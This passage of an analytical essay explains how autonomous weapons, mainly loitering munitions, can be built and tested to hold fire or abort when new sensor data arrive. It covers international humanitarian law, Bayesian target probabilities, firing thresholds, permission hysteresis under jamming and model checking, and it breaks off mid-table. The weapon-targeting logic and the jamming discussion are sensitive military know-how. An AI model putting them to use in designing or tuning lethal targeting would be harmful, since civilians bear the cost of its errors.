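# Verifying that autonomous weapons hold fire when the information changes

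## What restraint means in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces already use several kinds, including loitering munitions (small uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area and dive on a target when they find one) and guns that shoot down incoming missiles. These weapons act on data from their sensors, and the data can change during an attack.

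Suppose soldiers have taken over civilian utility trucks to carry troops to the front, and a commander sends a loitering munition to attack such trucks along a stretch of road. The munition's camera picks up a truck of the right shape heading in the right direction. The software classifies it as a target, and the munition begins to dive. A few seconds later, sharper images show a family sitting among furniture and bedding. The first classification was reasonable given the data available then, but the later images should stop the attack. This example is invented, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks in military use could easily strike similar trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

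Restraint means not applying force because the current evidence or authority does not justify it. A weapon withholds when it holds fire before release, and it aborts when it stops or diverts an attack already under way. A weapon that has flown outside its permitted area or past its permitted time should hold fire, however certain the software's classification.

### Which weapons the definition covers

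The definition given above follows the policy of the United States Department of Defense. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls it the standard view, because the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars hold something close to it. It doesn't require technical sophistication, so a landmine can qualify. It also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they can select and engage targets without the operator's input. Some governments have preferred much narrower definitions. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. The paper also reports that the Group of Governmental Experts, the forum in which states discuss these weapons under a United Nations convention, agreed on a definition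 in 2026, though only for lethal systems.

The broad definition suits the study of restraint, since a simple weapon can need stopping as much as a complex one. It still excludes many weapons with some autonomy in targeting. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey that found 154 such systems, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition.

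"Select" has a narrower meaning here than it may seem. People normally choose the category of target, and the software finds a member of that category by comparing sensor data with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as indicating a target. A missile that homes on one particular vehicle chosen by an operator therefore falls outside the definition, though the problem of the late image still applies to it.

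### The engagement, step by step

Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development of weapons, divides the process into three stages in its 2019 paper on target profiles. Sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions. Military doctrine divides the process into more steps. Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, for targets that appear at short notice, NATO forces find, fix, track, target and engage, then exploit and assess the result.

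In the truck example, the first chance for restraint comes before launch, when only people make the decisions. They choose the target profile, the stretch of road and the length of the mission, and they can hold back if they judge that refugees are too likely to use the road that day.

Once the munition is in the air, its camera searches for objects that stand out from the background. When it detects one, the software compares the object with the target profile, usually by checking a score against a threshold. If the match is poor, the weapon holds fire. If the match is uncertain, it may wait, which for a loitering munition means circling and collecting more images. Waiting uses up fuel, and the truck may meanwhile drive into a village, where any strike would do more harm.

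Tracking comes next. If the truck passes under trees and a different truck comes out, the earlier classification doesn't apply to the second truck. Sari calls the safeguard against this error "individuation", which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the attacker assessed. He notes that the Norwegian military manual requires an attacker who has lost sight of a person to identify that person again. Software needs an equivalent rule for vehicles, and the weapon should return to waiting or withholding when it loses track of its target.

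The weapon then commits to the attack, which happens when a gun or missile launcher fires or a loitering munition starts its dive. This is the last point at which the weapon can hold fire, and the natural point to ask an operator. United States policy, for example, requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set limits to terminate it or obtain further operator input. For asking to help, the operator needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene and a means of doing so, such as a working communication link, according to the 2019 ICRC report.

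Once the dive begins, only an abort can save the family, and there is little time for one. Suppose the munition starts its dive 600 metres from the truck at 60 metres per second, so it will strike in 10 seconds. Its software needs half a second to process an image, and the munition then needs 2.5 seconds to steer clear. The last abort time, the latest moment at which new information can still change where the weapon strikes, is therefore 3 seconds before impact. It comes earlier if the decision goes through a person. If the video takes 1 second to reach the operator, the operator takes 3 seconds to recognise the family and react, and the command takes 1 second to travel back, the total is 7.5 seconds, including the time to steer clear. The operator can then act only on images from the first 2.5 seconds of the dive.

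An abort also has to end safely. The munition might climb and resume circling, fly to empty ground or disable its warhead. The 2019 ICRC report cautions that even an immediate stop can do harm, such as when a self-driving car halts on a busy highway. A diverted munition can likewise do harm where it lands.

### Four outcomes, and the problem of silence

Sorting engagements by what the weapon did, and by whether it should have done it, gives four outcomes.

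| | Valid target; attack authorised and justified | Not something the weapon should attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon strikes | Correct attack | False engagement |
| Weapon holds fire | Missed engagement | Correct restraint |

Reducing one of the two kinds of error tends to increase the other. Article 36 observes that a very narrow target profile may reject real targets whose sensor data do not match it closely enough, while a crude one is more likely to lead to force against the wrong things. A designer can always reduce false engagements by raising the weapon's threshold for firing, but the weapon will then miss more real targets.

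Neither error is necessarily a breach of the law. As Sari stresses, the legal duty to check a target is one of conduct, which requires attackers to do what is feasible, so a false engagement can follow an honest and careful effort. If the images of a truck were too ambiguous to justify an attack, holding fire was restraint rather than a missed engagement, even if the truck later turned out to be carrying soldiers.

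The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill with confidence. In Article 36's model, the weapon applies force only when the sensor data match the profile and other conditions allow it. Doing nothing is the default, and many states of the weapon produce it. The munition above the road may have processed the new images and rejected the target. Its fuse may have failed, or its software may have crashed. An opponent may have jammed its communication link, so it never received permission to attack. Or smoke may have covered the road and left the camera with nothing to classify. In each case, an observer on the ground would see only that the munition did not strike.

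A munition with a dead camera would get a perfect score on a test of restraint that drove 100 civilian trucks past it, because it would not fire at any of them. Not firing is evidence of restraint only if the same weapon would have struck a valid target under the same conditions, and if its internal records show that the new data arrived and changed the decision.

Even when a weapon really does abort, the reason may have little to do with civilians. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. Sari reports the manufacturer's claim that it aborts automatically if the radar stops emitting before impact. But switching off a radar does not make it a civilian object, and losing the signal that identified the target does not tell the munition who is nearby.

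### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that it has special protection, as a hospital does. The same duty applies if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The family in the truck falls under the first part. A truck full of soldiers that pulls into a crowded market could fall under the second. The ICRC considers the duty customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty.

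This duty falls on people. During the treaty negotiations, some governments argued that the duty to take precautions could realistically apply only to high commands. State practice has since moved the other way. Sari cites the British manual, which places responsibility on whoever has discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. He also explains that the drafters treated those who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because the planners' observations may have been partly wrong, or the circumstances may have changed. A pilot who saw the family would have to break off the attack, but a loitering munition has no pilot, and without a communication link nobody can see the images from its camera.

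Lawyers disagree about how far software can fill that gap. In the ICRC's view, a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The ICRC considers the attack to begin when the weapon is activated. At that point, users must satisfy themselves that every possible strike will be lawful, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. On that reading, a weapon that holds fire after activation is legally cancelling or suspending an attack that has already begun. The ICRC wants designs that let a person monitor the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. If another feasible weapon would allow human intervention and reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to choose it.

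Sari disagrees about what an attacker can settle at activation. He argues from the neighbouring duty to verify targets, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), which applies to the particular object that the weapon will strike. An attacker may know in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but cannot tell whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry until the weapon has found it, so part of the checking must happen after activation. With the Harpy, people make the legal judgement that hostile radars are lawful targets, and the machine does much of the remaining verification by gathering signals, assessing how well they match and picking out the individual radar.

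An older disagreement about the nature of the law underlies this. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguish two readings. The first is that the law regulates effects, so an armed force may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. The second is that the law also requires human evaluation and judgement. They find that the existing rules do not settle the question in general. Article 57(2)(b) adds a difficulty because it does not specify to whom the change must become apparent. If the image showing the change exists only in the memory of a munition three seconds from impact, it is hard to say that the change has become apparent to anyone.

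Sari seems right that checking cannot end at activation, and the ICRC also accepts that advance instructions are not enough. It proposes keeping autonomous weapons away from targets whose status can change quickly, which would rule out attacking the trucks. Evidence about the software is necessary on either reading. If only effects count, this evidence makes up most of the argument that the weapon is lawful. If human judgement is also necessary, the commander still needs to know how the software will respond before deciding whether to activate it.

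### What the evidence must establish

Reliability is how consistently a weapon functions as intended. Predictability is knowledge of what it will do, and with what effects, in particular circumstances. The 2019 ICRC report illustrates the difference with a landmine, which may be reliable in that it explodes every time something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in a narrow sense, since anyone can understand how it works. But the person who lays it cannot know who will step on it or when, so its consequences are unpredictable. The truck-hunting munition could have the same fault. It might abort every time its camera gets a clear view of civilians, but its user cannot know whether dust, darkness or a canvas cover will block that view.

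Engineers draw a second distinction, between verification and validation. (Their "verification" differs from the legal duty to verify a target.) Verification establishes that a weapon meets its specification, while validation establishes that the specification is right for the purpose. Suppose the specification for a radar-hunting munition requires an abort within half a second of losing the signal. Tests could verify this completely, but the specification would still be inadequate where civilians shelter beside a radar that keeps transmitting, because nothing in it responds to their presence. Validation is particularly hard here because the law is abstract. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) explains that legal principles are difficult to translate into concrete specifications, especially because many of those involved lack legal expertise, and warns that the result can be features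 that do not comply with the law.

Kwik traces a chain from the developer through acquisition and evaluation to the commander and the operator. Three groups along this chain need evidence for different decisions.

Designers need to know why a weapon held fire or failed to, so that they can repair the right part. A count of aborted attacks is of little use to them without a record of the sensor data and how the software classified it.

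Operators and their commanders need to know how the weapon will behave on a particular road in particular weather, how late they can still intervene, and what else fits the target profile. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to heat from any vehicle engine. A commander who intends to hit armoured vehicles with it has to realise that civilian cars match the profile too.

Regulators, including the officials who carry out legal weapons reviews, decide whether a state may field the weapon and under what limits. They need evidence that covers its normal and expected uses, and new evidence when a modification changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, contains 43 scenarios for discussing such decisions, set on land, at sea and in the air. It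 lists legal questions for each scenario and leaves the answers to states.

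## How new sensor data can lead to a decision not to fire

A weapon can hold fire for the right reason only if its software can weigh a new image against the data it received before. A standard way to do this is Bayesian updating, which revises the probability that an object is a valid target each time data arrive. A second rule sets how high that probability must be before the weapon fires, by comparing the consequences of firing at an invalid target with those of not firing at a valid one. Real weapons may use cruder methods, such as a fixed limit on a classifier's score, but any method has to account correctly for both the combined data and the consequences of each mistake.

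### Updating the odds

In an invented example, a loitering munition searches a forest track for mobile rocket launchers. Reconnaissance suggests that of every ten large vehicles on the track, nine are launchers and one is a civilian lorry of similar size. The prior odds that a vehicle is a launcher, before the munition examines it, are therefore 9:1, a probability of 90%.

The munition's camera takes an image, and the software labels the vehicle a launcher. To know how far this should raise the odds, the designer needs to know how often launchers receive that label and how often lorries do. Suppose 80% of launchers receive it and 8% of lorries. The label is then ten times as likely to come from a launcher as from a lorry, and statisticians call this figure of 10 the likelihood ratio. In odds form, Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

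new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds rise from 9:1 to 90:1, which is a probability of 90/(90 + 1), or 98.9%. Counting vehicles gives the same answer. Of 1,000 vehicles on the track, 900 are launchers and 100 are lorries. The software labels 720 of the launchers and 8 of the lorries as launchers, a ratio of 90 to 1.

As the munition circles, its thermal camera detects no heat from the part of the vehicle where a launcher's generator would normally be running. Suppose 10% of launchers and 50% of lorries look like this. The likelihood ratio is then 1/5, and the odds that the vehicle is a launcher fall to 18:1, which is still a probability of 94.7%.

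A sensor's likelihood ratio depends on the conditions in which it is used. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) models a sensor whose ability to classify objects depends mainly on its distance from them. An image may deserve a ratio of 2 at long range and 10 at short range, and a report that an area is empty is also weaker evidence from far away. The model assumes that the sensor never produces a false detection, which simplifies a simulation but would be unsafe to assume in a weapon. Dust, darkness and viewing angle also change the ratio, so a single accuracy figure for a classifier is of little use in judging a particular reading. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly faults critics of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and the same objection applies equally to a manufacturer who quotes one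 reassuring percentage.

### When the odds justify firing

Let p be the probability that the object is a valid target, C_false the cost of a false engagement and C_missed the cost of a missed one. If the weapon fires, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because firing is a mistake only when the object is not a valid target. If it holds fire, its expected cost is p × C_missed. Firing is the cheaper choice when

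p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

which is the same as requiring the odds to exceed C_false / C_missed.

Suppose the commander judges a false engagement to be 50 times as bad as a missed one. The threshold for firing is then 50/51 (98.0%), or odds of 50:1. After the first image the odds were 90:1, so the munition could fire. After the thermal view they are 18:1, so it holds fire. If a missed engagement counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss at 18:1 is 2.6 units from firing and 0.95 from holding fire.

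Holding fire is therefore correct, even though the vehicle is almost certainly a launcher. Of every 19 vehicles that produce this evidence, 18 are launchers and one is a lorry, so the rule lets 18 launchers escape to avoid destroying one lorry. A commander who finds that unacceptable does not accept the factor of 50.

Engineers cannot measure that factor, because it is a judgement about civilian lives and military need. It affects the decision to fire as much as the sensor data does. With a factor of 10, the threshold falls to 90.9%, and the munition would fire even after the thermal view. A factor of 100 raises the threshold to 99.0%, and the munition would not have fired on the first image alone. A low factor might be justified for a gun that protects a ship from missiles, since one missed missile could sink the ship.

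### Evidence that overlaps

A few seconds later the munition's ordinary camera captures the vehicle from the side, and the software again detects the outline of a launcher. Suppose 80% of launchers and 20% of lorries produce this result from the side, giving a likelihood ratio of 4. If the side view is independent of the first image, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher rise from 18:1 to 72:1, a probability of 98.6%, and the munition may fire.

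But the two results come from the same camera and software, so a lorry with long pipes under a tarpaulin that fools the software from the front could fool it again from the side. The calculation therefore has to use the rate at which lorries that have already produced the first result also produce the second. Suppose that rate is 40% rather than 20%, while launchers still produce the second result 80% of the time. The ratio is then only 2, the odds reach 36:1, and the munition has to withhold fire.

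| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a launcher | Probability | Above 98.0%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance only | – | 9:1 | 90.0% | No |
| First image | 10 | 90:1 | 98.9% | Yes |
| Thermal view | 1/5 | 18:1 | 94.7% | No |
| Side view, if independent | 4 | 72:1 | 98.6% | Yes |
| Side view, if correlated | 2 | 36:1 | 97.3% | No |

The side view looks the same in the last two rows. Designers have to estimate the overlap beforehand, from data in which both views cover the same vehicles. If they ignore it, the error compounds. If the software treated ten frames of video as independent, each with a supposed ratio of 4, it would multiply the odds by more than a million, although all ten might show the same tarpaulin.

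Sari notes a similar precaution in the Danish military manual, which requires the intelligence behind a target to consist of several types of information, preferably independent ones. For a munition, this favours sensors that work on different physical principles. A camera and a radar are less likely to produce the same error than two views from one camera, though a well-made decoy might produce false readings in both sensors.

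### Waiting, and the last abort time

The cost rule compares firing with holding fire permanently. A loitering munition can usually also wait for more data, and the same calculation can be used to decide when waiting is worthwhile.

Suppose the munition has the thermal view but has not yet seen the vehicle from the side. If it gives up now, the expected loss is 0.95 units. If it waits, it will fire only if the side view shows a launcher. In the independent case, there is an 18 in 19 chance that the vehicle is a launcher, which the side view fails to confirm 20% of the time, adding 0.19 units for missed launchers. There is a 1 in 19 chance that it is a lorry, which the side view wrongly identifies as a launcher 20% of the time, adding 0.53 units for false engagements. The total is 0.72 units, so waiting is better than giving up if the delay itself adds less than 0.23 units. It may well add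 more, since the launcher could fire its rockets in the meantime.

In the correlated case, the side view cannot change the decision, because even a favourable result leaves the odds at 36:1 and the munition would still hold fire. Seeking a different kind of evidence or searching elsewhere would be more useful.

Once the munition dives, it can wait for new data only until the last abort time. If the dive takes 8 seconds and the munition needs 3 seconds to process an image and divert, the last abort time is 5 seconds into the dive. If the thermal view arrives at 4 seconds, the munition can still turn away. If it arrives at 6 seconds, the software may calculate the new probability correctly, but too late to divert.

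The dive also reverses the effect of doing nothing, so a software stall that would make the weapon hold fire before release lets the attack go ahead during the dive. A careful design would therefore have the munition divert at the last abort time unless its latest evidence still passes the threshold. This means the munition may have to abort before all the evidence is available. For example, if the thermal view arrives at 4 seconds and the side view would take another 2, the munition has to abort at 5 seconds, even though the side view might have supported the attack.

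### Why passing the threshold does not make an attack lawful

A commander cannot defend an attack simply by showing that the probability was above 98.0%. The principle of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at military objectives, and the threshold covers only part of what the principle requires. It covers even less of proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm.

States have never agreed on how certain an attacker must be, and Sari describes a wide range of standards. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I calls for attackers to seek more information even when doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because wartime intelligence is rarely complete. France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Norway allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target, and Britain gives an object the benefit of the doubt only when the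 doubt is substantial. The United States requires a good-faith belief that the target is lawful and rules out speculation. The munition in the example holds fire on a vehicle with a 94.7% probability of being a launcher, although that vehicle would pass Norway's test.

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the level required depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification. The cost rule is similar only in that its threshold also varies, depending on the two costs.

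The calculation starts from the traffic on the track, but the legal duty concerns the particular vehicle that the munition will strike. If reconnaissance had put the prior odds at 60:1, the munition would have passed the threshold before taking any images. The defence of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, made a comparable argument in court when it sought to justify attacks by the character of the areas in which they took place. The Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected this and held that the distinction between civilian and military must be made case by case. High prior odds may be a good reason to search a track, but they cannot replace an examination of the vehicle.

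Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target. After the first image, the cost rule permitted the munition to dive at 98.9%. The munition had a working thermal camera and enough fuel to circle, so another look was feasible, and it changed the result. A commander who had set the munition to fire as soon as it passed the threshold would struggle to show that he had taken all feasible precautions.

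Proportionality raises a different problem, because p measures only what the vehicle is. A launcher beside a crowded clinic is still a launcher. One could add the expected harm to bystanders to the formula as a further cost, H, that the weapon incurs when it correctly hits a launcher. The threshold then becomes

C_false / (C_false + C_missed − H)

With H at half a unit, the threshold rises from 98.0% to 99.0%, and the first image is no longer enough to justify firing. If H equals or exceeds C_missed, no probability is high enough. The formula at least prevents confidence about the target from justifying a strike by itself. But someone still has to estimate H for that place at that moment and judge what harm would be excessive, and the law sets no fixed ratio for weighing civilian lives against destroyed launchers.

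Sari argues that nobody can make this judgement before the weapon has found its target, since the harm depends on where the target is and who is near it. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its data to a person, which slows the attack. Designers can try to automate the judgement, though nearly all experts agree that current AI cannot do it. Or they can program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which requires much less of the software but severely limits the weapon's usefulness. He adds that avoiding every risk to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding every risk to people, since buildings, vehicles and crops are almost everywhere.

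Of the options engineers can build, disengaging is the closest to restraint. The munition would test separately for the vehicle's identity and for the presence of civilians, and would stop the attack if either test failed. The civilian test can also be wrong. If the sensors cannot see into the clinic, a report of no civilians is weak evidence that none are inside.

### How the calculation goes wrong

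The arithmetic is easy, and a weapon can perform it perfectly while still reaching the wrong answer. Most errors enter through the numbers.

**Stale data.** Sensor data describes the world at the time it was collected. Suppose the vehicle in the example passes under trees after the first image, and there is a 10% chance that the munition is now following a different vehicle, which is equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry. The probability that the munition is about to strike a launcher falls from 98.9% to 94.0%, so it should hold fire. Software that still used the old figure would attack. Reconnaissance can also go stale. If the launchers left the area overnight, the prior odds of 9:1 no longer apply.

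*The First AI War*, an analysis of fighting in March 2026 by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says that outdated data often affect decisions that militaries speed up with AI. It describes people who have too little time to cross-check the data. An autonomous weapon has even less opportunity to do so unless its designers timestamp each piece of evidence and give older evidence less weight. Under the manual on air and missile warfare that Sari cites, attackers should use sufficiently up-to-date sources and allow for enemy disinformation.

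**Overconfident classifiers.** Many classifiers report a confidence score, which may not match how often they are right. Testers can measure this match, called calibration, on recorded data. Small calibration errors can reverse a decision. In the example, the first image justifies firing only if its true likelihood ratio exceeds 50/9, or about 5.6. If the designers believed the ratio was 10 but it is 4 in field conditions, the true probability is 97.3% and the munition attacks when it should hold fire.

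A subtler mistake is to count the prior odds twice. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on images in which nine out of ten vehicles were launchers, and its confidence for a new image is 99%, or odds of 99:1. Those odds already include the 9:1 mix of the training images, so the new image contributes a ratio of only 11. An engineer who multiplies the 99 by the prior odds of 9:1 gets 891:1, when the correct figure for this track is 99:1. With the inflated figure, the thermal view would leave the odds at about 178:1, and the munition would continue its attack.

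**Objects outside the training classes.** The example assumes that every vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. A classifier trained only on these two classes has to divide its confidence between them, even when the camera shows a fire engine. A fire engine with a long ladder on its roof may look much more like a launcher than a lorry, so the classifier may label it a launcher with high confidence.

Even a few such objects can change the result. Suppose that of the 100 civilian vehicles among the 1,000 on the track, 90 are lorries and 10 are fire engines, and that the software labels 80% of fire engines as launchers. The vehicles labelled as launchers in the first image then include 720 real launchers, about 7 lorries and 8 fire engines. The odds that a vehicle with this label is a launcher are 47:1 rather than 90:1. This is just below the threshold, so the munition should not have fired even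 before the thermal view.

An autonomous weapon may encounter objects unlike those in its training data. This is a form of distribution shift, in which the conditions a system meets in use differ from those it was trained in. Designers can add an "unknown" class or a separate check for unfamiliar images, and have the weapon hold fire when an image is classed as unknown or fails the check. The check cannot be perfect, because nobody can list everything the weapon might encounter.

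Sari identifies a related weakness in weapons such as the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that compares images from its camera with learned representations of a target type. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, the feature that defines its targets. Weapons like the SPICE-250 instead use visible characteristics as a proxy for the legally relevant ones, so the quality of their checks depends on how strongly the two are correlated. For example, a vehicle that looks like a launcher can get a high score even if it isn't one.

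### Losing and regaining permission to fire

These errors matter most when the data fluctuate. In the example, the munition had permission to fire, lost it after the thermal view and may have regained it after the side view. An opponent who can disturb its sensors or its radio link might be able to cause such changes. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, addressed this in an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the United States Military Academy.

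He examines the permission state, the set of actions the weapon's software may take at a given moment without new human input. He describes a loitering munition that loses its data link while smoke or interference degrades its sensors. Its software correctly removes the permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link comes back for a moment. If the software restores permission by reversing the rule that removed it, the munition can attack again at once. When the evidence fluctuates around the limit, permission may come and go repeatedly, which he calls "permission flapping".

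Armed forces are familiar with graded permissions. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (The Blaze, 2026) explains that American commanders set one of three levels for the use of weapons. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. In that system, a commander changes the level. Oktenli addresses what software may do within the level the commander has approved, and he stresses that legal authority stays with people.

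His proposal has four parts. First, designers would declare what evidence each type of action requires. Navigating, tracking a target, recommending an attack and carrying one out would each have their own conditions, such as working sensors, recent data, agreement between sensors, or a position outside protected areas. Legal reviewers would see these conditions before the weapon entered service.

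The second part is hysteresis, a rule that makes a permission harder to regain than to lose. If a mandatory condition fails, the weapon loses the permission immediately. To regain it, the weapon needs good evidence that persists, independent corroboration, fresh input from an operator, or a combination of these. A single clean image after 30 seconds of corrupted data should not be enough to restore the permission.

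Third, each recovered permission would remain tied to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data or the classifier version changed before the weapon fired, the permission would lapse and the software would have to check again. This would deal with the truck that passes under the trees. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposed a precursor, in which a weapon continuously generates and processes coded keys for a specific target until it neutralises the target or aborts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue drone whose authority lapses when it reaches limits in its mission plan while out of contact, but leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

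Oktenli wants testers to record the permission state throughout a simulated electronic attack and check whether permission returns too early or continues after the evidence for it is gone. A Pentagon manual on testing autonomous systems already calls for trials under electronic attack and with degraded sensors, but he points out that it does not make the permission state a standard measurement.

*Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a ground-robot project that Oktenli published in March 2026, uses hysteresis to control a robot's level of autonomy. Software calculates a trust score between 0 and 1 from the robot's sensors. The robot drops to a lower level of autonomy when the score falls below 0.6 and can return only when it rises above 0.8. It must also spend a minimum time at each level before moving up, and it may change level no more than twice in 10 seconds. If the score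 ran 0.58, 0.65, 0.59, 0.70, a single limit of 0.6 would make the robot drop and return twice, whereas the two separate limits would make it drop once and stay at the lower level.

For the launcher, a designer might let the munition fire at odds above 50:1 but require 100:1 to restore permission after it is lost. If the software treats the side view as independent, the odds come to 72:1. That is enough for a first attack but not to restore permission, so the munition continues to hold fire. If the software has overlooked the correlation, the true odds are only 36:1 and the stricter limit has prevented a mistake.

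A theoretical drawback of hysteresis is that the same three observations can lead to an attack in one order and restraint in another. In Bayesian updating, the order of the evidence does not affect the final odds. If the side view had come before the thermal view, the odds would have risen from 90:1 to 360:1 and then fallen to 72:1, and the munition would never have lost its permission. A designer who fully trusted the likelihood ratios would have no reason to accept this dependence on order. The reason to use hysteresis is the suspicion that the ratios are wrong or that an opponent has influenced them, and a recent loss of permission is some evidence of both.

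Oktenli reports no tests of his proposal on a weapon. He also doesn't set a recovery time, because he thinks the rule should vary with the weapon and the mission. His related work on the robot supports the proposal only weakly. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal, he reports 350 simulation runs in which his system produced unsafe actions at a rate of 3.4%, compared with 42.3% for a simple threshold. These are his own figures. For the physical trials he proposes in the same paper, he defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the robot's current level of autonomy. A low rate by that measure would show that a robot obeys its limits, but it would be little evidence that a munition recovers permission to fire at the right moment.

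### The jamming objection

If interference removes a weapon's permission to attack, an opponent can jam continuously to create an area where the weapon never fires. This is a serious objection because jamming is already routine. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons can continue to a target after jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre. He called this an absolute necessity for militaries that face heavy electronic warfare. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine could increasingly choose their own targets when jammed. The United States also wants to depend less on data links. In May 2026, Military Embedded Systems quoted David Breede, a senior acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, on the need to operate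 "completely untethered" to radio links.

Oktenli replies that the opponent is attacking the weapon's sensors and communications anyway, and that leaving its permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He wants commanders to decide before the mission what the weapon may still do when its data are poor. The weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A munition might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, follow a vehicle, relay data or return to a designated area. It might also keep permission to attack certain types of target that several independent onboard sensors can identify, while other types would require outside confirmation.

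He also argues that instant recovery would give the opponent influence over when the weapon may fire, which is more useful than a sanctuary. If a single good reading restores full permission, the opponent can exert this influence by controlling the gaps between short bursts of interference. Such bursts can also take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

The reply is convincing when jamming cuts only the radio link. A munition whose cameras still show the vehicle could keep permission to attack without contact with its operator, if its commander had approved that in advance. For a target such as the refugees' truck, where a person's judgement may be essential, the commander could make a working link a condition of attack. The reply is weaker when smoke or interference affects the sensors. Several may fail together, in which case the permission to attack lapses entirely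 and the opponent gains some protection from that weapon. Tracking the launcher or reporting its position may help another unit, but the munition still has not hit it.

That may be acceptable for a loitering munition near civilians, and the cost threshold is a way to express this. Short-range air defence is a harder case. Suppose interference briefly interrupts a gun's radar and the recovery rule then requires 5 seconds of clean data. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, which may be most of the distance over which the gun could have stopped it.

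## Mathematical proof and runtime monitors

The rules for losing and regaining permission to fire are logical, so engineers can use formal verification to try to prove that a weapon's software follows them in every case. In the most common form of verification, engineers describe the software as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and write the required behaviour as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then examines every state the software can reach. If the formula fails anywhere, the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

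### Writing the rule as a formula

For the munition that hunts rocket launchers, a designer might start with this sentence: if a mandatory condition fails before the last abort time, no release follows until the munition validly regains permission. Release here means the start of the dive. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the sentence becomes

□((fail ∧ ¬late) → (¬release W restored))

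The box means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if, then". "Late" is true once the last abort time has passed. W means "weak until", so the munition must not release until permission returns, and must never release if permission never returns. An ordinary "until" would also require permission to return eventually, which the designer cannot guarantee.

The formula has a gap that is easy to miss in the English sentence. If the condition fails during the dive, release has already happened, and a munition that carries on to impact obeys the rule as long as it doesn't start a second dive. The designer therefore needs another formula, in which ○ means "at the next step":

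□((released ∧ fail ∧ ¬late) → ○ aborted)

A munition that never fires satisfies both formulas, just as the munition with the dead camera got a perfect score for restraint. To rule this out, the designer can run the checker on □¬release, which means that release never happens. The proof should fail, and the counterexample will show a sequence of events that leads to release, so the designer can see whether the target was valid.

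### An old permission and a new target

Suppose the munition's software has five states, with these rules:

- **Search.** When the camera finds a vehicle, the software gives it a track number and moves to *track*.
- **Track.** If the evidence about the vehicle passes the firing threshold, the software stores a permission and moves to *permitted*. If it already holds a stored permission, it moves there at once.
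- **Permitted.** If the evidence falls below the threshold, the software deletes the permission and returns to *track*. If the camera loses the vehicle, it returns to *search*. Otherwise it may start the dive and move to *released*.
- **Released.** If a mandatory condition fails before the last abort time, the software moves to *aborted*.

Each rule looks sensible. A programmer might have let the software reuse a stored permission so that the munition would not have to repeat its whole assessment after briefly losing the picture.

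The checker starts in *search* with no permission and lists every state the software could reach in one step. It then does the same from each of those states, and continues until it finds no new ones. With two vehicles on the road, there are 21 reachable combinations of the software's state, the vehicle in view and the vehicle whose assessment led to the permission. One mandatory condition is that the munition still has the vehicle it assessed in view, and the shortest path to violating this condition takes six steps.

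| Step | What happens | State | Track number | Stored permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The munition begins its mission | Search | None | No |
| 1 | The camera finds a launcher | Track | 1 | No |
| 2 | The evidence passes the threshold | Permitted | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | The launcher passes under trees | Search | None | Yes |
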